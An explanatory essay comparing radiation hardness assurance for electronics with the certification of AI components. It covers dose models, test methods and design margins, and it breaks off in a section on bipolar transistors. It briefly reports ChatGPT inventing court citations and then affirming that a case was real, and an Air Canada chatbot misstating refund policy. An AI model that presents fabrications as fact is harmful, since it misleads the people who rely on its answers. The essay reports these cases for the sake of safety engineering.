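# Worst-case testing across operating conditions: what radiation qualification of electronics can and cannot offer the certification of AI systems

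## How radiation makes electronics fail, and how AI components fail

Radiation qualification shows, by test and analysis, that a type of electronic part will meet its requirements in a stated radiation environment. Engineers qualify parts for spacecraft, weapons and particle accelerators. They expose samples to gamma rays, protons or heavier ions at chosen doses, dose rates, voltages and temperatures, and measure what changes. The results depend on the operating conditions as well as the radiation. A chip that survives with its power off may fail with the power on, and one that passes at room temperature may develop a destructive short circuit when hot. These tests are part of hardness assurance, which runs from describing the radiation environment to deciding which parts to use.

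An AI component is any part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as the image detector in a car or a language model that drafts documents. Its failures also depend on conditions, chiefly the input it receives. Radiation engineers have decades of experience with parts that fail only under particular combinations of conditions, so their methods may help in testing AI. How much they help depends on what goes wrong in each kind of component.

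### Three kinds of damage

The slowest kind of damage comes from ionization. Radiation knocks electrons loose inside a chip, some of the charge gets trapped in the insulating layers, and the chip's electrical properties drift as the charge builds up. Engineers measure this exposure as total ionizing dose, the energy absorbed per unit of mass. The international unit is the gray, one joule per kilogram, but American radiation engineers mostly use the rad, a hundredth of a gray, and rate parts in krad (1 krad is 1,000 rad). A krad would warm a block of silicon by only about a hundredth of a degree, so the damage doesn't come from heat. Different materials absorb different amounts of energy from the same beam, so precise dose figures include the material, as in rad(Si) for silicon or rad(SiO₂) for silicon dioxide. The dose rate, measured in rad per second, also matters, because some parts degrade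 more when they receive the same dose slowly.

Few electronics on the ground collect enough radiation dose to matter. Hodson, Pellish and colleagues (2021), in NASA's *Avionics Radiation Hardness Assurance (RHA) Guidelines*, name nuclear medicine, nuclear reactors and particle accelerators as the exceptions. The closest everyday case is probably a circuit board near a hospital radiation source, which ages in a way the same board in an office would not.

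Radiation can also displace atoms. A particle with enough energy knocks an atom out of its place in the crystal, leaving a gap there and a stray atom elsewhere. These defects disturb the movement of charge. They cause bright spots in camera images taken in the dark, reduce the power of solar cells and dim light-emitting diodes. Engineers usually measure exposure by fluence, the number of particles that have crossed each square centimetre, and convert it into an equivalent number of particles of a single energy so that they can reproduce the damage with one beam. Gamma rays displace very few atoms, so, as Hodson and colleagues point out, a gamma test can estimate how well a part will withstand ionizing dose but not displacement damage.

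Ionizing dose and displacement damage accumulate, so they make a part more likely to fail as the mission goes on. A single-event effect needs only one particle, which leaves a trail of charge through a sensitive spot. The result ranges from a flipped bit (an upset) to a short circuit or burnout that destroys the part. In a constant environment, a single-event effect is as likely in the first second of a mission as in the last, so Hodson and colleagues want it considered for every mission, however short or mild. Two more quantities describe these effects. Linear energy transfer (LET) is the energy a particle deposits per unit of path in a material, in MeV·cm²/mg. The cross-section is the number of observed events divided by the fluence. If ten million particles per square centimetre cause 100 upsets, the cross-section is 100/10⁷ = 10⁻⁵ cm².

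In a recent example, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot on 30 October 2025 when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The event lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) relayed in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the fix might affect a significant share of a fleet of about 6,000 jets. The fault lay partly in software. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a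 cosmic mystery?*, explains that Airbus had found that a recent software release for one of the flight-control computers was susceptible to upsets, and told airlines to go back to the previous release.

The claim that a particle caused the dive is an inference, though a reasonable one. According to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), engineers found no physical damage to the computer and no flaw in its design, and inferred a flipped bit by ruling out everything else. The lack of physical evidence is expected because a flipped bit disappears as soon as the computer writes new data over it. The magazine traces the particle to an exploding star and Airbus points to the Sun, while researchers quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* thought the Sun's role unclear. As of August 2026, the NTSB had not published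 its final report.

Upsets are not rare. SIDC, the solar data centre at Belgium's Royal Observatory, cites an estimate that aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per gigabyte per hour at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, some days after the JetBlue flight. Nearly all such errors are harmless, because the design catches them or the affected bit does not matter. According to ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* (2025), satellite operators have reported destroyed components, but the aviation industry has not.

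### Charge in the oxide

Accumulated ionizing dose does most of its harm through one mechanism, and the testing rules are hard to understand without knowing it. The transistors in most digital chips are switches. Each has a metal or silicon electrode, called the gate, insulated from the silicon underneath by a thin layer of silicon dioxide. In an n-channel transistor, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons to the surface of the silicon. Above a certain gate voltage, called the threshold voltage, the electrons form a channel through which current flows. Below the threshold, the switch is off.

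Ionizing radiation creates pairs of charges in the oxide: electrons, and the positively charged vacancies they leave behind, which physicists call holes. Some pairs recombine at once. The electrons that escape recombination leave the oxide quickly. Holes move far more slowly, and a share of them stick at defects, often close to the silicon. The oxide now holds a positive charge of its own, which attracts electrons just as a positive gate voltage would. If *N* charges per square centimetre sit next to the silicon, the threshold voltage moves by

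Δ*V* = −*qNd*/*ε*

where *q* is the charge of one electron, *d* the thickness of the oxide and *ε* its permittivity, a constant of the material. Take 10¹² trapped charges per square centimetre. In an oxide 10 nanometres thick they lower the threshold by a little under half a volt, and in one 100 nanometres thick by about 4.6 volts, more than the whole supply voltage of many chips.

An n-channel transistor with a lowered threshold may leak current because it never switches off completely. A p-channel transistor switches on with a negative gate voltage, and the same positive charge opposes that voltage, making the transistor harder to turn on. The thick oxides that isolate neighbouring transistors can also trap enough charge to open a path for current underneath them. Shaneyfelt writes in *Total Dose and SEU Hardness Assurance Qualification Issues for Microelectronics* that this kind of leakage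 limits the radiation hardness of most commercial integrated circuits. Modern gate oxides are so thin that they trap little charge, but Hodson and colleagues warn against treating a recent chip as immune, since some newer transistor shapes have brought the problem back.

The voltages on a part during testing affect how much damage it takes, because the electric field across the oxide pulls electrons and holes apart before they can recombine. The damage also keeps changing after exposure. Trapped holes gradually disappear, faster when the part is warm, while other defects build up at the boundary between oxide and silicon and can push the threshold voltage of an n-channel transistor back up, sometimes past its starting point. A part measured an hour after a quick exposure may therefore behave quite differently from the same part after ten years in orbit.

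### Who qualifies a part, and what the result is worth

The manufacturer, the test laboratory and the project that will use the part all take part in qualification. A manufacturer can qualify for the US military's Qualified Manufacturers List, which approves the production process as well as the finished chips. *Advanced Qualification Techniques*, by Winokur, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, describes this approach as building hardness in through statistical process control, which means monitoring the features of the process that affect radiation response and keeping them within limits. The US Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), in its guidance *Radiation Hardness Assurance (RHA)*, accepts parts from a listed manufacturer at their rated level without further tests, as long as the application stays within the specification. For parts from unlisted suppliers, NAVSEA expects radiation response to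 vary significantly and requires characterization, screening and testing.

Laboratories supply the radiation for testing. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs four gamma-ray sources, two of cobalt-60 and two of caesium-137, and uses them to qualify its own chips and commercial ones. Each project then has to decide what the test results mean for its own spacecraft or weapon. In *Radiation assurance for the space environment*, Barth, LaBel and Poivey set out the steps. Engineers describe the radiation the mission will meet, find out how sensitive each part is, analyse the worst case for the circuit it sits in, and compare the level at which the part fails with the level it will receive. The ratio of those two levels is the design margin. Engineers repeat these steps several times because the parts list, the spacecraft's layout and the mission's length tend to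 change.

Qualification testing produces a rating, such as a total dose in krad at a stated dose rate, voltage and temperature, or a stated LET up to which no destructive event occurred. People can easily read more into a rating than it contains. Barth and colleagues note that when a manufacturer advertises a part as "rad-hard", the word almost always refers to total ionizing dose and usually implies nothing about the effects of displaced atoms or single particles. Shaneyfelt, who worked on these test methods at Sandia, writes that a test method is a tool for engineers but "provides no explicit guarantees or assurances for every device type", technology or environment, and that the user must judge whether the results apply. Hodson and colleagues likewise write that single-event testing "does not guarantee part performance; testing only characterizes it".

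Certification is a separate step from qualification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition, under which an outside body confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets its requirements. In aviation that body is a public authority, which accepts a product for a stated use and can later revise that acceptance. On the day Airbus sent out its alert about the A320, the European and American authorities both issued emergency directives on the affected computer. Qualifying the parts does not guarantee that an authority will certify the product, or that a certified product won't fail because of an interaction nobody examined when qualifying its parts.

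### A component without a data sheet

A voltage regulator's data sheet specifies the expected output, its limits, and the range of inputs and temperatures over which those limits apply. Failure then means output outside those limits under the stated conditions, and two engineers with the same instruments will agree on whether it has occurred.

An AI component rarely comes with a complete specification. Programmers of ordinary software write the rules that govern its behaviour, but in machine learning a training procedure derives the rules from examples. Tambon and colleagues observe that a specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. It usually cannot cover them completely. Nobody has a full written description of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, for example, which is why developers use examples. Older methods of software testing are much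 less effective for such components. The aviation software standard DO-178C, for instance, calls for tests of the conditions that contribute to each decision in a program, but a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition with numbers fixed in training, and it contains few written decisions to test.

Once training is over, those numbers normally stay the same, so the component is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. (Language models usually choose each word by a random draw, so their answers vary from run to run, but the function that sets the probabilities does not change.) The component can give a wrong output even when every transistor works to specification. Safety engineers have recognised this type of failure for some years. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, and Tambon and colleagues take from it the idea that an algorithm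 can work as its makers trained it to but not as they intended.

Tambon and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving programme killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, and each time the label changed it lost track of where she was heading. Learned behaviour caused only part of this failure, since people had written the code that discarded her earlier path. But the system had logged no faults, so a hardware engineer would have said it was working normally.

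The best-known failure of a language model occurred in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated, including their names, dates and quotations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Here too, nothing had broken. The model had produced text that resembled legal citations, which is close to what one would expect after training on a great deal of legal text.

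AI components can also suffer hardware faults. They often run on graphics processors, and New York magazine cites a study in which the average one had a flipped bit every 3.2 years. Particles strike at random, so if an engineer runs the same calculation again, the error will almost certainly be gone, whereas an AI component that computes a fixed function will repeat a wrong output whenever it gets the same input. Aircraft designers guard against upsets by running a calculation on three channels and taking a vote, as Daniels describes, because one particle will disturb only one channel. Voting among three copies of the same image detector would not catch its mistakes, because all three would make the same mistake when given the same image.

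### The question

Can an engineer carry out each task of a radiation qualification on an AI component when nobody can list in advance the inputs that will make it fail? If a task cannot be done, what could replace it, and how much could a certifying authority safely conclude from the result? There seems to be no established literature comparing the two fields, so any link between them is an inference from each field's documents and is only as good as the argument for it.

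The tasks, in the order in which a planner meets them, are these:

1. Describe the conditions of use, which for an AI component means writing down its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work.
2. Choose the dose rates, voltages and temperatures for accumulated-dose tests.
3. Test for failures caused by single particles.
4. Search for the inputs on which an AI component fails worst.
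5. Turn the test results into a claim about failure rates.
6. Keep the item in the field the same as the item on the test bench.
7. Limit the harm from failures that the tests miss.
8. Put all of this into a qualification plan that satisfies the current rules.

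## Describing the conditions of use

A qualification test requires a target dose, such as 300 krad, but a mission plan contains only dates, a trajectory and drawings of a spacecraft. To derive the dose from the plan, radiation engineers estimate the particles outside the spacecraft, calculate how many get through its walls, and convert those into a dose and a particle spectrum at each part. People who test an AI component also start from a plan of use, and have to turn it into a description of the inputs the component will receive.

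### From a trajectory to a dose

Planets with strong magnetic fields trap electrons and protons in belts, the Sun emits bursts of protons and heavier ions, and cosmic rays arrive constantly from outside the solar system. Each source has its own models. For electrons in Earth's belts, the old standard, AE-8, gives long-term averages. Among newer models, Hodson and colleagues name IRENE for the belts and ESP for solar protons. IRENE gives percentiles as well as averages, so an engineer can design for a bad year instead of a typical one.

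Nobody can forecast the solar storms that a particular mission will meet. ESP therefore gives a fluence that a mission of a certain length has, say, a 95% chance of staying below. At 95%, one such mission in twenty should meet more protons than its designers planned for. Physics does not determine which percentage to use. European projects follow ECSS's *Methods for the calculation of radiation received and its effects* (2008), a standard from the joint standards body of Europe's space agencies and industry, under which customer and supplier agree on the level of risk and report it next to the margin.

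The record behind these models is short. Satellites have measured solar protons only since the 1960s, while tree rings hold traces of a burst around the year 775 that was far larger than any storm measured since. CREME96, a widely used model for single-event effects, takes the storm of October 1989 as its worst case and so leaves out anything larger. ESP fits the sizes of recorded storms with a curve in which large storms become steadily rarer up to some maximum, and it estimates that maximum from the same record. ESP can therefore allow for a storm somewhat larger than any in its data, but its estimate of the maximum depends on only a few decades of measurements.

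The next step, called transport, is to calculate how much radiation gets through the spacecraft's walls. ECSS accepts three methods. In the crudest, an engineer treats the spacecraft as a plain aluminium shell and reads the dose off a curve of dose against thickness. With better drawings, the engineer can run straight lines outwards from the part through a model of the spacecraft and add up the material along each line. The most rigorous method, Monte Carlo simulation, follows particles one at a time as they scatter and slow down. Some programs follow them inwards from space, while others save time by tracing them back from the part, because few incoming particles would ever hit a target as small as a chip.

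Electrons zigzag through metal, so a method that assumes straight paths can underestimate the dose. ECSS cites a study in which two versions of this method needed correction factors of about 2 and 3.4. Each increase in wall thickness also reduces the dose less, because electrons that slow down in metal emit penetrating X-rays. The calculation gives engineers a total dose for each part, which they use to assess slow damage, and a spectrum of the number of particles at each energy or LET, which they use to assess single-event effects.

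No link in this chain is exact, so engineers add a design margin. According to ECSS, the margin has to cover errors in the particle models, chance surges in the belts, errors in the shielding calculation and in the test, and differences between the tested parts and those that fly. Engineers know the rough size of some of these errors. A gamma dose from cobalt-60 is typically accurate to within 10%, whereas the intensity of an accelerator beam may be off by 30% if nobody measured it at the time. Under ECSS, a designer who has already assumed the worst-case environment adds no further margin for the environment, because that would cover the same error twice.

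### The Europa Clipper budget

NASA launched Europa Clipper in October 2024 to study Europa, a moon that orbits inside Jupiter's radiation belts. McClure (2021), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, set out the spacecraft's radiation budget. The tour planned at the time had 51 Europa flybys in just under four years. For that tour, a model of Jupiter's belts predicted a dose of 2.88 Mrad (1 Mrad is 1,000 krad) for silicon inside an aluminium sphere with a wall 100 mil (about 2.5 mm) thick. An earlier plan with 46 flybys had come to 2.50 Mrad. The project capped the mission dose at 3 Mrad, which left the trajectory planners a little room, and designed everything else to that cap.

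Few chips survive 3 Mrad. The project therefore put most of the electronics in an aluminium vault with walls about a centimetre thick, where the dose falls to a twentieth. It then applied a design factor of 2:

3,000 krad ÷ 20 = 150 krad in the vault

150 krad × 2 = 300 krad as the goal for parts

The figure of 20 comes from the transport calculation for this vault and these particles, and would differ elsewhere. In the provisional spacecraft layout that McClure presented, four units slightly exceeded 150 krad, which the team did not regard as a problem. A unit at 160 krad with 300 krad parts still has a margin of nearly 1.9. For single-event effects, the team considered only protons above 50 MeV, since slower ones do not get into the vault. They then multiplied the number of these protons by five.

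Some parts could not reach the goal. The SDRAM chips the team knew of tolerated at most 100 krad. A chip that tolerates 100 krad has a margin of 2 only where the dose stays below 50 krad, so it needs its own shielding. The team found only one suitable commercial flash chip for bulk storage, and the spacecraft has to erase and rewrite it after every 25 krad of dose. Shortly before launch, the project also learned that some of its transistors might fall short of their rating because of a problem with the parts rather than the margin calculation.

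### A camera that looks for runways

The equivalent document for an AI component is its operational design domain (ODD), a term from the self-driving car industry. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) lay out an ODD as a table in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Each row names a feature of the scenery, environment or moving objects, marks it as included or excluded, and gives a range and a unit. For the AI component itself, they add columns for how often each value occurs and which sensor supplies it. If the table includes two conditions, it also includes their combination, so a component that must cope with mist and with dusk must cope with mist at dusk. Anything missing from the table is assumed to be harmless, and the developer has to check that assumption.

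The ODD for a runway detector shows how much such a table can cover. The detector draws a box around the runway in a picture from a camera on the aircraft's nose, and later stages use the box to estimate the aircraft's position. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) wrote an ODD for this task in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, and Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) revised it in *LARD 2.0*.

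| Condition | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Angle of the approach path below horizontal | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |
| Pitch (nose down or up) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
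| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Runways the aircraft could be approaching | one | one or more |

Both versions require a runway with a striped threshold marking, and both assume good weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) specifies clear daylight and no fog for a similar detector. Designers may narrow an ODD like this as long as something switches the system off outside it, much as Clipper's planners chose a trajectory that kept the dose under 3 Mrad. But a narrower ODD makes the system less useful. Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues, and the 2024 version did not cover them properly.

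The first six rows specify the camera's position and direction, but not the image it records. When Cappi and colleagues restated their ODD in terms of images, the first result was "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which they admit nobody can use. Bougacha and colleagues unintentionally measured part of this variation when they sent the same camera positions to five sources of imagery, three based on satellite photographs and two on flight simulators, and got different ground textures and renderings from each. One entry in the ODD therefore corresponds to at least five images, even before accounting for tyre marks, wet asphalt, a low sun or dirt on the lens.

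There are about 10^7,600,000 possible colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 256 levels for each colour. Nearly all of them are random noise, but nobody can write down a rule that picks out the ones showing a runway, just as nobody can for pedestrians.

Even the six numbers are hard to cover. Dividing each into ten steps gives a million combinations, and the 2026 dataset has about 30 camera positions for each of some 980 runways, which can cover at most 3% of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes merging related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, and then setting the size of the steps. This makes the number of combinations manageable, but someone has to decide which differences will not affect the detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole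 ODD, but how a developer should demonstrate this remains open.

Ranges also leave out how often each value occurs. Bougacha and colleagues drew positions evenly from across their ranges, whereas real approaches cluster around the standard path. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes an input inside the ODD from one that fits the distribution considered in training. A radiation model gives the number of particles at each energy, but an ODD with only ranges is like a list of energies without particle counts. Engineers can use it to choose test conditions, but not to predict how often something will go wrong.

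### A language model that takes free text

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes writing ODDs for AI systems in general, including models that handle several kinds of input. It observes that most audits examine a system's general properties without stating where it will operate. For a system that takes free text, such as an airline's chatbot for passengers, the ODD might include English and French, adult passengers, messages of up to 500 words, and questions about bookings, baggage and refunds. It might exclude attachments.

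Some of these rows work as well as those for the runway detector, because software can count words and reject attachments. The row for topics is much less effective. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. His question would have satisfied every row of the table, so the ODD does not distinguish it from the thousands of refund questions that such a chatbot might answer correctly.

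Text also lacks the order that makes sampling efficient. If a voltage regulator works at 5.0 and 5.2 volts, an engineer can reasonably expect it to work at 5.1. Two messages have no such midpoint, and adding the word "not" to a message can reverse the right answer. A text of 50 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^250 forms, and a tester who has tried a million of them cannot say how far the next one is from the nearest of those already tried.

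Enforcing the boundary is a further problem. A crew can switch off a runway detector based on a weather report, but deciding whether a message is about baggage requires understanding the message, which in practice probably takes a second learned component. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which deals with numerical conditions, rules out learned detectors for enforcing an ODD because each would need an ODD of its own. Such detectors may still be unavoidable for free text.

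### Is a processor any different?

Aircraft already contain parts that no one outside the manufacturer fully understands. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, considered whether the rules for one such part, the commercial processor, could also serve for machine learning. Aviation rules allow confidence in a processor to rest on its years in service, its many users and the falling number of newly discovered faults. This record carries over from one product to the next because all software uses the processor through the same instruction set, a strict list of the operations the processor can perform. A learned component usually has one specific task, and the white paper argues that its operating domain may vary significantly more. Good service in one setting would then be weaker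 evidence of how it will perform in another.

AI systems, like processors, have strict input domains in the literal sense. A runway detector takes a fixed-size grid of numbers, and a language model takes a sequence from a fixed vocabulary. A processor's inputs are also too numerous to enumerate, since two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs. The processor's advantage is that its instruction set defines the correct result for each pair.

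In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain rare pairs of numbers wrongly. The fault depended on the input, as faults in AI components do, and Intel's tests before release had missed it. But anyone could show that an answer was wrong, and once engineers had traced the fault to missing entries in a lookup table, they could work out which other pairs would fail. Software testers call a group of inputs that all reveal the same fault an equivalence class. Delseny and colleagues find these classes extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels.

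In this narrower form, the argument no longer applies to every learned component, because some are more like a processor than a runway detector. One example is the system on which Werner and colleagues tried their method, which warns pilots of a possible collision. Its ODD consists largely of numbers, such as airspeeds up to 600 knots and climb or descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's inputs are also numbers. The network is a compressed copy of a large table of warnings, so its developers know the right output for every entry and can store a correction wherever the network gets one wrong.

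The argument still holds for cameras and text after the newer work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) finds tree-like lists too simple for a complex ODD and favours formal models of objects and their relations, but still accepts that nobody can list every driving situation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives the boundary from recordings, so it can cover only what someone has recorded. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), on farm machinery, warns that loose definitions lead to "fuzzy" boundaries. These methods describe the scene better, but none of them specifies the correct output for each input, as the instruction set does.

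The white paper assumed that a learned component would be dedicated to a specific task, but many products now share one language model, just as many share a processor. This only weakly revives the case for relying on service records, because a good record of answering baggage questions is poor evidence of how well a model will do legal research when there is no specification of what the two tasks have in common.

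### What a margin of 2 could mean

Clipper's design factor works because radiation dose can be doubled and because, in most parts, a higher dose does more harm. Delseny and colleagues list the machine-learning equivalent, a definition of risk that can express a "safety reserve", among their open problems.

Some image conditions can be measured on a scale. If a camera's noise shifts each pixel by about 5 brightness levels out of 255, an engineer can test the detector at 10 and call that a margin of 2. Blur can be measured by its width in pixels, and contrast is measurable too. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating the weather in an ODD into ranges of contrast and brightness, and giving reasons for each translation.

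The reasons matter because a factor of 2 on one scale is a different factor on another. In uniform fog, the contrast of a distant object falls to a fraction

*C* = e^(−3.9*d*/*V*)

of its original value, where *d* is the distance and *V* the visibility, by convention the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. For a runway 3 km away, a visibility of 6 km leaves about 14% of the contrast and a visibility of 3 km leaves 2%. Halving the visibility has cut the contrast by a factor of seven. A claim of a margin of 2 therefore means little until the engineer names the scale. Nor must harm grow steadily along it. A learned detector might miss a runway at moderate noise and find it again at a higher level, so a pass at double the expected noise does not vouch for the levels in between.

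Bougacha and colleagues add a tolerance band, the "Extended ODD", around the permitted approach cone, and their benchmark takes account of runways in both regions. The band is close to a margin for the geometry of the approach. One reason for it is that the imagery sources disagree slightly about where runways are, so a camera position just inside the cone in one source may fall just outside it in another. Like a radiation margin, the band allows for known errors in describing the conditions. However, it is a difference in distance and angle rather than a ratio like the radiation margin, and it does not protect against an odd shadow in the middle of the cone.

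Most of what can go wrong has no scale of severity. We can't say how many times more severe a truck parked on the runway is than a tyre mark, or put a ratio on two refund questions. Radiation engineering has a precedent in single-event effects, for which ECSS bases the margin on acceptable risks and rates. A margin of 2 for a chatbot could likewise mean showing that it fails at half the permitted rate. But ECSS warns that predicted single-event rates can be wrong by a factor of ten, even though those predictions start from a calculated particle spectrum. A factor of 2 would give little protection for a component whose input distribution is largely a guess.

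## Choosing the conditions for accumulated-dose tests

Once the environment calculation has produced a dose, such as the 300 krad goal for Europa Clipper's parts, a test engineer has to choose how fast to deliver it, what voltages to apply during exposure, and at what temperatures to expose and measure the part. Reproducing the mission's conditions is rarely practical. A satellite part that collects 100 krad over ten years receives about 0.3 millirad per second (mrad/s) on average, while the standard test runs at 50 rad/s or more, over 150,000 times faster. Engineers therefore need good reason to believe that the fast test does at least as much damage as the slow mission. They have it for many chips, but the belief turned out to be wrong for one common family.

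### The American procedure

The usual American procedure is Method 1019 of MIL-STD-883, the US military's collection of test methods for microchips. Turflinger, Kruckmeyer and van Vonno (2019), in *Test Method 1019 (Total Ionizing Dose)*, describe it as arguably the best-known radiation test method in the world. Version 1019.9, printed in *MIL STD 883K*, runs as follows for chips made of MOS transistors, the gate-and-oxide switches that fill most digital chips:

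1. The engineer picks samples at random from parts that have passed their electrical tests, measures them, and keeps at least one unexposed as a control. The samples normally go through the manufacturer's usual baking first, because heating before irradiation can change the result.
2. The samples go in front of a cobalt-60 gamma source, inside a lead and aluminium box that keeps out low-energy scattered radiation. They receive the specified dose at 50 to 300 rad/s and about 24°C, with whatever voltages cause the most damage.
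3. The engineer starts measuring them at room temperature within an hour. If a higher dose step follows, exposure resumes within two hours of the last one.
4. Samples that pass receive another 50% of the specified dose.
5. They spend 168 hours (one week) in an oven at 100°C, again under the worst voltages.
6. The engineer measures them a last time. A part meant for space has to pass both rounds of measurement.

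At 100 rad/s, a dose of 100 krad takes about 17 minutes and the extra 50% takes another eight, so the oven step takes up nearly all of the test time.

The deadlines are tight because the damage starts to change as soon as the exposure stops. Engineers short the pins together while they carry parts to the tester, since leftover voltages would speed up the changes. If the tester is in another city, they may pack the parts in dry ice within 15 minutes, which gives them up to three days to test the parts.

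Most of the dose in space comes from electrons and protons, but the tests use gamma rays, which Shaneyfelt attributes mainly to historical practice. Gamma rays from cobalt-60 reproduce the effect of electrons well, but protons leave denser trails of charge, in which more of the electrons and holes recombine before they can cause damage. In one comparison, protons of 60 to 200 MeV had only 65 to 85% of the effect of the same gamma dose. A gamma test may therefore overstate the damage in an orbit where protons dominate, which errs on the safe side. Low-energy X-rays reproduce the effect of protons more closely.

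### Why one measurement is not enough

The two kinds of damage in an n-channel transistor peak at different times. Trapped holes, which make the transistor leak, fade after the exposure. Interface traps, which are defects at the boundary between oxide and silicon, keep building up and make the transistor switch late and deliver less current.

Suppose that just after a fast exposure, the trapped holes have shifted the transistor's threshold by −0.8 volts and the interface traps have shifted it by +0.2, a total of −0.6. Years later, the holes contribute −0.1 and the interface traps +0.6, a total of +0.5. At some point in between, the two shifts cancel and the threshold returns to its original value. An engineer who measured the part only at that moment would find a normal threshold, although the part had been too leaky before and would be too slow later.

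The room-temperature measurement records the leakage near its peak. Heating the part then removes much of the trapped charge while the number of interface traps grows, so a week at 100°C approximates years at low dose rates. Engineers call the late rise in threshold voltage "rebound".

Shaneyfelt gives two reasons for the extra 50% of dose. Engineers are often unsure which voltages are worst during the exposure and in the oven. Transistors irradiated hot also end up with a larger threshold rise than transistors irradiated at room temperature and baked afterwards, and the extra dose is large enough to cover the difference. A manufacturer may omit the extra dose after showing by experiment that the chosen voltages are the worst ones and that the chip's speed, output current and minimum operating voltage do not recover in the oven. The extra dose may not make up for everything engineers don't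 know about the worst case, because these tests normally hold the voltages constant, and transistors that switch during exposure often rebound more.

The fast exposure can also be too harsh. In a slow mission much of the trapped charge would disappear as the dose came in, so the leakage would never reach the level seen an hour after a fast test. Method 1019 therefore offers a second chance to a part that drifts outside its limits but still works. The engineer leaves it powered at room temperature and measures it again later, after a time no longer than

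*t* = *D*/*R*

where *D* is the specified dose and *R* the highest dose rate expected in use. For 100 krad and 10 mrad/s, *t* is 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. Since *D*/*R* is the shortest time in which the mission could deliver the dose, the part never gets longer to recover on the bench than it would in flight.

The oven test may no longer find anything. Turflinger and colleagues report that no Texas Instruments product or technology has failed it, and that the company's chips come out of the oven as they were before irradiation. This is one chipmaker's experience, and the chipmaker also has to pay for the tests. The three engineers, one of whom works for the company, still kept the oven test in their proposal for a new version because they consider rebound a valid concern.

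### Revisions, and the European method

The US military first released Method 1019 in 1978. That version allowed dose rates from about 1.7 to 2,500 rad/s. A rewrite in 1991 narrowed the range to 50 to 300 rad/s and added the oven test. Later versions added special tests for bipolar parts, the rules on dry ice and, in 2013, testing at cryogenic temperatures. Turflinger and colleagues complain that the method has been "stitched together over the years" and can be read in more than one way.

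In September 2019 the US military split the standard and moved methods 1000 to 1999, including this one, to the Department of Defense's *Environmental Test Methods for Microcircuits Part 1* (2019). A standards catalogue lists the US military's April 2024 edition of that volume as current. Texas Instruments' *TPS7H4013-SEP Total Ionizing Dose (TID) Radiation Report*, revised in June 2026, still describes tests to version 1019.9, which suggests that the rewrite proposed in 2019 has not replaced that version.

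Europe's counterpart is ESCC 22900. When Shaneyfelt compared the two methods in 2007, the European one offered two ranges of dose rate, 1 to 10 rad/s and 0.01 to 0.1 rad/s, both slower than the American standard. After the exposure, parts spent 24 hours at room temperature and then a week at 100°C, as in the American method. They received no extra dose, because the European method required a separate evaluation beforehand to identify the worst conditions. The American method used the extra dose to make up for not having that information.

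ECSS's *Radiation hardness assurance* (2025), the current European standard for space projects, refers to both methods. Turflinger and colleagues would like the two to converge, but one obstacle is the upper limit of the European low-dose-rate range, 0.1 rad/s, which they call controversial. At that rate, a test to 100 krad takes under 12 days. The American test for low-dose-rate effects runs at 0.01 rad/s or less.

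### Parts that degrade more when the dose comes slowly

In a bipolar transistor, a small current into a terminal called the base controls a larger current. The gain is the ratio of the larger current to the smaller. The transistor has no gate oxide, but oxide covers the silicon surface around the base. Trapped charge and interface traps there waste part of the base current, so the gain falls. Designers use these transistors in linear circuits, which handle smoothly varying voltages. Examples are amplifiers, voltage regulators, and comparators, which detect which of two voltages is higher.

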